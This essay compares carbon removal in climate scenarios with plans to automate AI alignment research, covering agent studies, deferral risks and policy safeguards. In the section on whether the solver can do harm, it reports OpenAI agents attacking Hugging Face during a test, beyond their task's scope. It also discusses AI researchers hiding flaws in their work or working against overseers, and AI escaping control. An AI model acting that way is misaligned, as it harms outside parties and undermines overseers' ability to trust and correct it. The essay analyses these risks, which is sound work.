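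The agents' success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. The measurements do not separate alignment research from other work. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

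Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the agent could not look up the findings. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

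The agents again ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of computing for its own reasoning, and an additional budget for experiments. The researchers scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Both authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The personas agent produced a minor result on alignment that interested its reviewers. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

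The agents' weak point was judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote papers about why nothing worked. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the agents' own review process, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the drafts, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and stopped with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

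The test covered only two papers, and the authors knew an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, and saw mostly the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Many useful pieces of alignment research also fall short of the standard for a NeurIPS paper.

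The results fit Carlsmith's expectation that people can check empirical research, since the experts easily saw that the papers were bad. They fit the other half of his argument less well, because the agents could not yet produce good research of that kind. The experiment did not test the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, which requires papers that are wrong but look right. Kirgis and colleagues note that two bad papers cannot show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

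### Is the promised researcher here?

Opus 4.8 beat 28 researchers' ideas in one study, but in the other it wrote two papers that experts rejected. The studies differed in several ways, but the most important difference was probably that only one task came with a score. Whether AI systems can do alignment research therefore depends on the kind of research.

| Kind of alignment work | State of the AI researcher | Best evidence | Who reported it |
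|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Present, though people often step in on longer tasks | OpenAI's usage records, and the engineering in both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs | OpenAI about itself, and outside researchers |
| Reducing a known failure that has a test | Present for small models, with one early result on a large one | Chen and colleagues' ten failures | Mostly Anthropic about its own model, with public code |
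| Open-ended experimental research | Partial: reasonable first ideas, poor judgement afterwards | Two rejected papers | Outside researchers |
| Conceptual research and overall safety assessments | Absent | None of these studies attempted it | Nobody |

In 2023 OpenAI promised a human-level AI researcher that people could ask to align a superintelligence. That researcher does not exist. Current AI systems are fast, cheap assistants that do best when people have already turned a problem into a test. The third row is likely to go out of date first, because Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

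## Where the comparison with AI alignment holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the carbon removal assumed in climate scenarios and plans to automate alignment research. Writers have compared climate change with AI risk in other ways, and one paper comes close to this comparison. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) charts future AI systems by how capable they are and how much they have of "Property X", a cluster of traits that includes acting independently towards goals, planning far ahead and understanding their own strategic position. A system high on both is dangerous unless somebody has solved alignment first.

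Matteucci and colleagues then replace AI with electricity. Capability becomes total generating capacity, Property X becomes carbon emissions, and solved alignment becomes "perfect carbon capture technology", which would let people burn fossil fuels without harming the climate. Without that technology, the world has to limit its energy use or switch to low-carbon sources. Ideally, they would have the world do both and develop carbon capture too. The AI counterparts are a cap on capability, a cap on Property X, and alignment research while developers slow down or turn to safer designs.

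Carbon capture stops CO2 at the chimney before it reaches the air, whereas carbon removal takes it out afterwards, often decades later. Capture matches the timing of automated alignment better, because developers need the solution before they run the dangerous system. The closest episode in climate policy may be "CCS-readiness", when companies built coal plants and said they would fit capture equipment later. But the capture analogy treats the solution as something people either have or lack, and the removal debate is about how they behave while they expect to have it.

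Other writers mostly compare the politics of the two problems. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks both are held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical fixes. An energy policy researcher writing in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its risks are also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want to apply resource caps, a tool from environmental policy, to AI.

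In *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that waiting for a solution to alignment "that may never come" could delay measures that people already need. Critics of carbon removal make a similar argument, though Großmann does not compare alignment with climate. He is criticizing anyone who expects to solve alignment once and for all, including people who want to halt AI development until it is solved.

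The comparison below therefore combines two separate literatures. For each feature, the verdict is that the climate critics' objection to deferral holds about equally well for AI, is weaker for AI, or is worse for AI, meaning that deferral looks even less justified there.

### Did the solver exist when people made the plan?

BECCS hardly existed when modellers put it into the 2.6 scenario, and no AI system could do a researcher's job when OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023. But OpenAI said openly that it would first have to build such a system, and it set itself a deadline, whereas the modellers assumed BECCS would be available from a certain date.

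AI has developed much faster than carbon removal. Three years after OpenAI's announcement, agents were running experiments and doing better than people's ideas on known alignment failures. Nearly two decades after the meeting in Noordwijkerhout, novel methods were removing only about 2 million tonnes a year.

However, today's carbon removal and AI agents fall short in different ways. Removal plants already do what the scenarios assume, such as storing carbon dioxide under Illinois, but the world needs far more of this removal. AI agents have mostly succeeded at research that comes with a score. Anthropic's write-up of its experiments on known failures contrasts this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say. The plan also needs AI that can do those tasks, and adding more agents that can raise a score may not provide it.

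Defenders of deferral can cite solar power, but its history is a better argument for investing in a future solution than for relying on one. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, according to the Second Thoughts blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, and governments and companies paid for research, subsidies and early installations during those decades. The same objection applies to plans to have AI systems solve alignment.

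### Who gains from waiting?

The modellers who added BECCS to the scenarios had little to gain from higher emissions, but others stood to benefit. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, says in *On the Moral Hazards of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that Saudi Arabia and ExxonMobil promote removal as a way to prolong the use of fossil fuels. An article on the website of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports that about 60 countries updated their climate plans in the two years after governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels, and that none set a target for cutting oil and gas production.

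In AI, the companies that expect to automate alignment research also build and sell the systems that need aligning. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. A plan that lets development continue suits these companies commercially, and they also do much of the evaluation of whether it is working. The energy researcher in Resources says that without federal rules, no company has an incentive to slow down.

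Two differences favour the AI companies. According to Second Thoughts, few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem for much of the industry's history, whereas many AI developers admit the danger and some support efforts to reduce it. AI developers would also suffer from their own mistake, because a catastrophe in the 2030s would harm the people who are profiting now, while the person who takes the money in Shue's revolver comparison is safe. This weakens his objection that one generation gambles with the lives of another.

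Most people at risk would still receive little of the profit, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Exposure to a danger also does not make people good at estimating it, especially when a high estimate would end their business. The objection is more serious for AI because the same companies propose the plan, profit from the delay and assess the results.

### Is there a known alternative?

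Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told Reuters in 2023 that the remedy for climate change is easy to recommend, "you just stop burning carbon", but that for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, The Star, 2023).

Emission cuts are well understood, and some clean technologies are now cheaper than polluting ones. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper or more useful than unsafe AI, so companies that don't care about safety would have no commercial reason to switch. Nobody knows whether human researchers alone could solve alignment, or how long it would take. A developer who gives up on automating the research therefore has no proven way to solve alignment.

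People could also decline to build the dangerous systems, an option as easy to describe as not burning carbon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, favours this option. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. There are also milder options. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that researchers know of about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the risk, and that none of them seems very hard.

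The main drawback of halting AI development is losing what the systems could do. People can replace a coal plant with wind turbines and still have electricity, but there may be no substitute for the medicines a superintelligence might discover. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent a career on climate change, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so the argument for restraint is harder to make for AI.

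Matteucci and colleagues think that people could get most of the benefits, including new drugs and progress on fusion power, from systems with little Property X. They expect the restrictions to have the most effect in areas that need a lot of independence and long-term planning, such as autonomous scientific discovery. An automated alignment researcher would do that kind of work, so a strict cap on Property X could rule it out.

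The objection is weaker for AI. A government that relied on future carbon removal neglected emissions cuts it knew how to make, while a developer who relies on automated alignment neglects only the option of stopping or slowing development. That option is real, but it does not provide AI's benefits in another way.

### Does the delay build the solver?

AI progress contributes directly to alignment research, because the systems that create the alignment problem would also do that research. Emitting CO2 does nothing to improve direct air capture. Economists can argue that delaying emissions cuts leaves more money to invest, and that later generations may be richer and able to pay for removal, but that depends on somebody setting the money aside.

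How much this helps depends on the pace of AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies develop AI twice as fast, they replace each generation of systems after half the time, so systems at any given level of ability have half as long to work on safety. Competition also encourages companies to put their staff and AI on capability instead.

The next generation of AI systems will do better research but will also be harder to align, so the plan depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of alignment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore asks whether people can automate alignment research as fast as capability research. One reason to doubt it is that alignment may have few tasks whose outcome is safe to test.

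Partial success could also bring dangerous AI sooner, because AI that seems safe could attract more funding (*AI Safety*, 2024). This effect is similar to mitigation deterrence, and the argument for it has the same weakness, which is that nobody has measured the effect.

Developers don't have to choose between full speed and giving up AI researchers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for how a company divides its computing power among customers, research on capability and research on safety:

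- Under a pause with safety, the company stops dedicated capability research and gives the freed computing to safety research.
- A safety floor takes computing from customers for safety research and leaves capability research alone.
- A ceiling limits the estimated monthly risk of catastrophe. The company slows down just enough to stay below the limit, and moves the freed computing to safety research.

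Under the first and third rules, today's AI systems keep working on alignment while the problem grows more slowly. In the model, a regulator must commit to a rule before knowing how productive safety research is, much as governments in the runs by Grant and colleagues had to set emissions before knowing whether carbon removal would work.

The objection is weaker for AI, and this is probably the largest difference between the two cases. It is weaker only to the extent that developers use the new systems for alignment work and give them time to do it.

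### Would anyone see a failure in time?

People can measure carbon removal in tonnes of CO2, though often poorly, especially for forests and soils. Still, anyone could see by 2025 that removal by novel methods had reached a fifth of what companies had announced, 25 years before the scenarios need billions of tonnes.

Alignment has no such unit. Second Thoughts notes that global warming can be measured objectively, while AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, cannot. If AI researchers fail to find a way to align the next system, developers will know they have a problem. But the failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe would look like success, because the safety assessment would be convincing but wrong.

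Bowkis and colleagues say that later research corrects such mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology. They add that in alignment, most findings could be right or wrong at any given time, and people might be unable to tell which.

A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay argues that capability research has an advantage over alignment research because developers can check it against revenue and, later, chip and electricity production, whereas they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be faulty. A comment on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gives an example of faulty judgement. Suppose an organisation holds an essay contest on what it gets wrong about AI risk, and its judges always give the prize to an essay saying that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI system trained on those judgements would not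 learn to tell the organisation that it was too complacent.

Starting with ordinary empirical work, as Carlsmith proposes, would catch many individual errors, but someone would still have to judge what the results mean for a much more capable system. The objection is stronger for AI than for carbon removal.

### Can people undo it?

If carbon removal fails, the world will be warmer than planned, and some of the damage, such as the loss of an ice sheet, would be effectively permanent. But the harm grows with the amount of warming, and a government that notices the shortfall can still cut emissions to prevent more warming.

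*Notes from the other existential risk* criticises the climate movement for letting people think of 1.5°C as a cliff, although scientists describe many thresholds at different temperatures. Its author suspects that AI has no clear cliff either. Second Thoughts agrees about most AI risks, such as spam and automated crime, but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so nobody can set a safe limit just below it.

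People may be unable to recover from a failure to align AI. *Second Thoughts* sees no plausible way for climate change to kill everyone, but thinks that AI could. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, also makes this contrast, saying that people may have "only one shot" at AI. If so, AI would have no equivalent of overshoot, in which temperatures exceed a target and are later brought back down. The likelihood of an unrecoverable failure is disputed, and people have recovered from the AI failures so far. But automated alignment is a plan for superintelligence, where the worst outcomes are most plausible, so the objection to counting on a future solution is stronger for AI than for climate.

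### Can the solver itself do harm?

Carbon removal can harm people by taking land and water from food crops. But a bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) plant can't hide its leaks on purpose, whereas an AI system working on alignment might deliberately hide flaws in its work.

People would have to ask this about an AI system that does alignment research. It would resemble the systems that need aligning, and it might have the problem it was supposed to solve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as writing that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". The agents weren't doing alignment research, and some people have played down the incident because the test deliberately ran without the usual safeguards. Even so, it shows that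 such agents can go beyond their instructions while appearing to recognise the limits.

Cotra described the resulting dilemma to 80,000 Hours. Checking everything done by the AI systems doing the research slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they give those systems the power to take over. She thinks it is crucial to find techniques that would justify relying on the results.

One way around this is to start with systems too weak to do much damage, on work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues' experiments did this, and Anthropic's write-up describes such work as comparatively safe to automate. This reduces the danger in the early stages, but the plan also includes later stages in which systems more capable than people do most of the research, so the objection is stronger for AI than for carbon removal.

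### How many must agree?

Climate change has billions of emitters. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a few leading AI companies and perhaps one or two dozen important states, and suggests that AI could therefore be easier to control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) seems to contradict this, saying that AI development involves more diverse actors than climate change and has more immediate competitive implications. Both can be right, because many people develop and use AI but few can train the most advanced systems, which are the ones that matter for superintelligence.

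The number of AI developers may not stay small. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, who warn that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

An agreement among a small group can also be hard to maintain. A country that breaks a climate agreement saves some money and adds a little to warming, but the other members' emissions cuts still help. Breaking an agreement on AI might give a company or government a decisive lead, and one dangerous system could be enough to cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

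*The AI Risk Spectrum* explains that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, worked because scientists clearly agreed on the risk, industry had other chemicals to use, and the treaty helped poorer countries pay for the change. AI has no comparable scientific agreement and, as described above, no clear substitute. An agreement is hard to reach on both climate change and AI, though for different reasons, and in both cases people use that difficulty as an excuse to wait.

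### How fast does everything move?

Modellers had decades between adding BECCS to their scenarios and needing it on a large scale, whereas OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI systems will probably be better than any human expert at every task people can do remotely from a computer.

One advantage of the short interval is that the people who make the promise will still be around to answer for it. The short interval also removes much of the financial reason for waiting, since discounting at 5% a year reduces a cost three years away by only 14%. In AI, the saving from waiting has to come from a cheaper or better solver, such as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

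The objection to relying on a future solution is stronger for AI than for climate, because there is much less time to notice that the plan is failing, agree on an alternative and carry it out. *Second Thoughts* adds that AI capability might jump suddenly, before people recognise the danger, while major climate events develop more slowly.

### The verdicts

| Feature | Removal in climate scenarios | Automated alignment research | Objection to deferral |
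|---|---|---|---|
| Did the solver exist? | Barely in 2007, and on a tiny scale in 2026 | Not in 2023, and only parts of it in 2026 | Holds |
| Who gains from waiting? | Fossil-fuel producers, but not most modellers | The companies that propose the plan | Worse for AI |
| Is there a known alternative? | Yes, emission cuts | Only slowing or stopping, with no proven human-only solution | Weaker for AI |
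| Does delay build the solver? | No | Yes, if developers use new systems for alignment | Weaker for AI |
| Would anyone see a failure in time? | Mostly, because people can count tonnes | Perhaps not, because people have to judge research | Worse for AI |
| Can people undo it? | Partly | Perhaps not at all | Worse for AI |
| Can the solver do harm? | Yes, to land, water and food | Yes, and it could work against its overseers | Worse for AI |
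| How many must agree? | Nearly all governments | A few companies and states, under strong competition | Holds |
| How fast does it move? | Over decades | Over years | Worse for AI |

The two rows where the objection is weaker could outweigh all the others, so counting rows would be misleading. If human researchers have no real chance of solving alignment in time, relying on AI researchers may be the best option even if it is dangerous. The break-even formula can show how much the choice depends on the human researchers' chances.

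### Two readers and one formula

In the formula, p is the chance that the solver works, c is the cost of acting now, D is the cost if the solver fails, and 0.4 is the cost if it works. For emission cuts, it assumed that acting now would succeed. Alignment needs one more input, q, the chance that slowing down and relying on human researchers succeeds. That route costs c, and also D if it fails, so its average cost is c + (1 − q)D. Waiting for AI researchers costs 0.4p + (1 − p)D on average. Waiting is therefore better when

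p > (qD − c) / (D − 0.4).

If q is 1, this is the earlier formula.

Suppose two people agree that a failure would be irreversible, and both set D at 100 and the loss from slowing down at 2. One thinks governments can slow AI development for long enough, and that human researchers would then have a 90% chance of success. The other gives human researchers only a 5% chance of succeeding in time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them.

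| | Slowing down is feasible | Human researchers cannot succeed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the human route works (q) | 90% | 5% |
| Relying on AI researchers is better if their chance of success is above | 88% | 3% |
| Average cost of the human route | 12 | 97 |
| Average cost of relying on AI researchers with a 50% chance of success | 50 | 50 |

Both people have the same estimate of 50% for the AI researchers, but the first rejects the plan and the second accepts it because they use different values for q. Neither has made an error in reasoning, so the first cannot persuade the second by explaining the formula again or repeating that failure is irreversible.

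Irreversibility alone doesn't determine which route is better. When D rises to 1,000, the two thresholds become 90% and 5%, almost exactly the values of q. If failure is bad enough, what is lost by slowing down hardly matters, and the best choice is whichever route is more likely to work. A very large D made it almost always wrong to delay emission cuts because cuts were certain to work, but when the alternative is uncertain, a large D makes both routes look dangerous.

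Cotra made a similar observation about speed to 80,000 Hours. People who worry about extinction expect AI to overturn society within a few years or even months, and want to stretch this to perhaps 10 years. Some people who want faster progress expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want to shorten that to 35. The two sides support opposite policies, but Rob Wiblin, her interviewer, suggested they might be aiming for a similar pace.

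The two people in the example have a third option, which is to slow down and also use AI researchers. A slowdown that costs 2 is worthwhile if it raises the AI researchers' chance of success by a little over two percentage points. The second person could easily believe it would, since extra time helps AI researchers too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes something similar in "Plan A", which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development to allow more time to solve alignment.

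The remaining disagreement is about whether a slowdown would last. Suppose it raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points if everyone keeps to it, but lowers it by 5 if it collapses, because less careful developers have caught up. The slowdown is then worth its other drawbacks only if it has more than a 28% chance of lasting. People who call a slowdown naive and people who call it essential may disagree mainly about how likely it is to last.

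The estimates for the two routes are probably linked as well. If alignment is much harder than most researchers think, AI researchers and human researchers could both fail. Someone who considers this likely has little reason to prefer either route and more reason to consider MIRI's proposal to halt development. A halt doesn't require anyone to solve alignment soon, but governments would have to maintain it until the problem is solved.

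## What the climate debate changed, and the counterparts in AI

Since about 2019, climate researchers have proposed rules to stop the prospect of future carbon removal from weakening present emission cuts. A few governments have adopted one of these rules, which limits how much removal counts towards a target. The others exist mostly in research papers. AI companies have not written rules to stop the prospect of AI systems solving alignment from weakening present safety work, but some of their commitments would have a similar effect. Anthropic has already dropped one of those commitments.

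### Limit the peak as well as the end state

A temperature target for 2100 lets a model exceed the limit earlier and then return to it by removing CO2. In 2019 Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, proposed that modellers choose when warming peaks, how high it gets, and whether the temperature then stays level or falls. Modellers set the peak by fixing the year in which CO2 emissions reach net zero and the total CO2 emitted until then. After that, the temperature trend depends on the amount of net CO2 removal each year.

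Under a limit on peak warming, promising net removal after net zero allows no extra emissions, because the peak depends on what people emit before then. In the worked example, which had no such limit, a promise to remove 500 billion tonnes after 2050 raised allowed emissions from 150 to 650 billion tonnes. The discount rate also has much less influence under the limit, since the model can no longer replace a cut in 2030 with net removal in 2080. Removal before net zero still counts, so it can balance residual emissions from farming or aviation.

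Nine modelling teams tested the idea in a comparison published in 2021. They used each carbon budget both as a total for the century that the model could temporarily exceed and as a limit on all emissions before net zero. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes, the limit brought net zero forward by 5 to 15 years and lowered peak warming by 0.08 to 0.16°C.

The limit costs more at first, reducing near-term GDP by 0.5 to 4.8% in the 1.5°C scenarios. By 2100, GDP was about 1.2% higher than in the scenarios that allowed overshoot, because the economy did not have to keep paying for deeper and deeper reductions. Most of the 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios were cheaper overall with the limit at discount rates below about 2%. These figures leave out the climate damage that a lower peak prevents, so they understate the benefits.

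Researchers have accepted the rule more readily for 2°C than for 1.5°C. According to Bednar, they now often interpret the Paris Agreement as requiring warming to stay below 2°C at all times and to be 1.5°C in 2100. Under that interpretation, 1.5°C is still an end-of-century target that depends on removal.

There was a practical reason for this. The nine teams found that if countries did no more than carry out their pledges until 2030, the lowest peak warming the models could reach was between 1.61 and 1.89°C. Once the world is certain to pass a limit, somebody has to choose a higher one, and governments can weaken the rule by raising the limit each time they are about to exceed it.

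### Set separate targets for cuts and removal

A net target specifies only what is left after subtracting removal from emissions. A country with a 90% net target can cut its emissions by 90%, or cut them by 80% and use removal for the other 10 percentage points. Separate targets for emissions cuts and removal would show which it intends to do.

The idea came up repeatedly in workshops and interviews in 2018 and 2019 with 80 officials, business people, academics and campaigners from nine countries. Around the same time, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, the American and Saudi delegations objected to wording that said such technologies should not replace faster emission cuts. Their objection is stronger evidence of intent than most of what the scenarios' critics had, though it doesn't show that either country would otherwise have cut emissions more.

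Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, recommend that governments require emission cuts and near-term removal at the same time but separately. According to a summary from KAIST, the South Korean university where one of them works, they also suggest separate carbon markets for the two.

Sweden was an early example. In 2017 its parliament adopted a target of net zero by 2045 that required emissions within the country to fall by at least 85% from 1990 levels. Supplementary measures, such as BECCS, extra uptake by forests, and emission cuts that Sweden paid for abroad, could cover the remaining 15 percentage points. The interim targets for 2030 and 2040 allowed these measures to cover 8 and 2 percentage points.

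The European Union's *European Climate Law* (2021) sets the limit with the widest reach. It requires net emissions to fall by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and allows no more than 225 million tonnes of removal to count towards that. According to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, the limit was meant to ensure enough emission cuts. The figure matched what the European Commission, the EU's executive, expected the land to absorb under existing commitments, so countries could not make up for smaller emission cuts by planting more trees.

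ClimateWorks' *Separating carbon dioxide removals from reductions* calculates that the limit turns the 55% net target into a 52.8% cut in actual emissions, which gives the EU separate targets for reductions and removals "in all but name". The Commission later proposed a separate target of 310 million tonnes for land-based removal in 2030. If the land absorbed that much, the 85 million tonnes above the limit would not count towards the 55%.

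The limit is still in the law, but the EU did not extend it when it adopted a target for 2040 in March 2026.

| | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Net reduction from 1990 | At least 55% | 90% |
| Share that can come from credits for cuts or removal abroad | None | Up to 5 percentage points, from 2036 |
| Removal that may count towards the target | 225 million tonnes | No limit |

*Carbon Removal Policy Summit*, published by Carbon Gap, a group that campaigns for carbon removal, criticised the EU's 2040 target during the negotiations for not separating emission cuts, temporary removal and permanent removal. It cited a Commission estimate that the EU would need up to 400 million tonnes of removal a year by 2040, nearly twice the 2030 limit. So some supporters of removal also want separate targets, because a clear removal target would give investors a reason to build plants.

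The new law also requires the Commission, when it proposes rules for the period after 2030, to ensure that other sectors do not have to make up the difference if forests absorb less carbon than planned. But a country may still use any surplus to offset emissions from other sectors. The rules can therefore weaken emission cuts in other sectors when forests absorb more than planned, without requiring deeper cuts when they absorb less.

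### Removal enters the EU carbon market

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed bringing permanent carbon removal into the EU Emissions Trading System. The system requires power stations, factories and airlines to have an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the number of new allowances falls every year. According to Global ELR's *European Commission Publishes EU ETS Review Proposing Significant Reforms* (2026), the Commission would auction 250 million extra allowances between 2031 and 2040 and use the money to buy the same amount of removal from BECCS and direct air capture.

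The 2019 proposal for separate targets had recommended nearly the opposite. It called for keeping removal out of existing carbon markets or, failing that, reducing the number of allowances by the amount of removal expected, so that removal would add to emissions cuts. The European Commission says its own proposal will give industry "more breathing space". Net emissions would be the same if all the removal arrived, but companies would emit 250 million tonnes more.

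The removal may also cost more than the allowances bring in. At €300 a tonne, roughly what European buyers recently agreed to pay, 250 million tonnes would cost €75 billion. Allowances briefly reached about €100 in early 2023, and at that price auction revenue would cover a third of the cost. The Commission would need much cheaper removal, much more expensive allowances or money from elsewhere.

The proposal does address a real problem, since hardly anyone has to buy novel removal. An average of 25 million tonnes a year would be about 12 times what novel methods removed worldwide in 2025. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Ambitious Co-scaling of Carbon Dioxide Removal and Decarbonization Delivers Better Climate Outcomes*, warn that pathways designed to avoid relying on removal can discourage investment in it. The technologies would then not be ready if governments broke their promises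 to cut emissions. They modelled a pathway that expands removal and emissions cuts as fast as possible, so that each can make up for a failure of the other. They describe it as an upper bound under ideal conditions, so it does not show that governments could afford to do both that quickly.

The same proposal contains a more useful precedent, although it concerns credits from abroad. From 2036 it would slow the annual cut in allowances to 1.7%, partly because the EU expects to buy such credits. By January 2033 the Commission would have to report on whether good, affordable credits exist. If they don't, the rate would go back up to 2.7%, according to ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon markets. The EU would decide in advance when to check its assumption about credits and what to do if it proved wrong.

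### Limit what a plan may assume

A separate target does not stop a government from choosing an unrealistic figure for removal. In *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal*, Deprez, Leadley and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers first estimate how much removal is possible without unacceptable harm to food supplies, human rights and wildlife, then look for pathways that stay within that limit. Governments would reserve the limited supply for the most legitimate uses.

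The EU's limit of 225 million tonnes is the closest one in force, but it covers only one region and reflects what officials expected forests to absorb rather than what would be sustainable. A global limit would be harder to agree on because countries would have to divide it among themselves, and each could claim that its own steel, flights or beef deserved a share.

Opponents can also reasonably ask how anyone would know the right limit. Limits based on land and biodiversity apply much less to direct air capture than to BECCS and new forests. A limit that is too low could hold back investment in a method that later turns out to be harmless, while one that is too high would let governments keep postponing emissions cuts. Governments could reduce this problem by starting with a low limit and raising it only when plants have actually removed the carbon expected of them.

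### Make those who rely on removal pay for it

In the scenarios, one generation emits the CO2 and a later one pays to remove it. Bednar's proposed carbon removal obligation would make a company that emits a tonne today legally responsible for removing it later. Until then, the company would also pay a regular charge for keeping the CO2 in the air.

In the earlier example, removing a tonne in 2080 costs only about $14 in today's money at a 5% discount rate, while cutting a tonne now costs $50, so the company would rather emit. A charge of just under $2 a tonne every year until 2080 adds about $36 in today's money, which makes the two choices cost the same. Any higher charge makes the cut cheaper. The charge also gives companies that build removal plants some idea of how many customers they will have and when.

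The obligation would also address a problem with ordinary carbon pricing. A carbon tax raises money while people emit more CO2 than they remove, but after net zero the government has to pay for the net removal. At 10 billion tonnes a year and $200 a tonne, governments would together spend $2 trillion a year, mostly on CO2 that earlier generations emitted. Bednar doubts that this would be politically sustainable and wants emitters to take on the cost in advance.

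The hardest problem is that a company may go bankrupt before it has removed its CO2. Some related proposals would require companies to deposit cash when they emit. Bednar prefers to treat the obligation as a debt that financial institutions can manage, which would tie up less money and leave more to invest in removal. But a deposit protects the public better if the company fails, and the debt is only as reliable as the institutions that guarantee it. Bednar proposes that governments first pay for the early growth of removal and then introduce the obligations. The scheme is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how companies would respond.

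### State how large a part removal can play

Many companies and governments say the world needs "both" removal and emission cuts. Markusson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 'doing both'*, argue that this can mean almost anything. Their examples range from the removal marketplace Carbonfuture, which said removal must happen "in tandem" with other measures, to the insurer Axa, which said cuts should come "first and foremost". Even Axa's wording leaves open how large the cuts should be and when they should happen.

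They want people who write about removal to state how much it can contribute compared with emissions cuts, which residual emissions it is for, and what could prevent it. They also want the industries and countries that have obstructed cuts to be named. One model they offer is a Club of Rome statement that by 2050 the world must stop burning coal without carbon capture, and must cut its use of oil, and of gas without carbon capture, by 60–90%. Readers can check a government's plans against these targets.

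Markusson and colleagues admit that careful wording will not be enough. They think some exaggeration is "virtually unavoidable", because people who want to develop a new technology have to interest others in it. In the experiments described earlier, messages about removal hardly affected public support for cuts, so better messages may not affect it much either. Clearer statements might matter more to officials, who have to turn them into targets.

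Markusson and colleagues do not always follow their own advice. They write that mitigation deterrence "could be causing" 0.3 to 1.5°C of overshoot, but they cite a worst-case calculation and a set of model runs, neither of which measured deterrence.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

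Anthropic's old pledge resembled a limit on peak warming because it applied at every stage of development. Under it, Anthropic could not have continued without adequate safeguards by arguing that a later system would provide them. Climate negotiators would also recognize the reason for dropping it, which is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its competitors carry on. Critics of carbon removal would add that a promise gives little protection if it ends when competition gets difficult, because that is when a company is most tempted to take risks.

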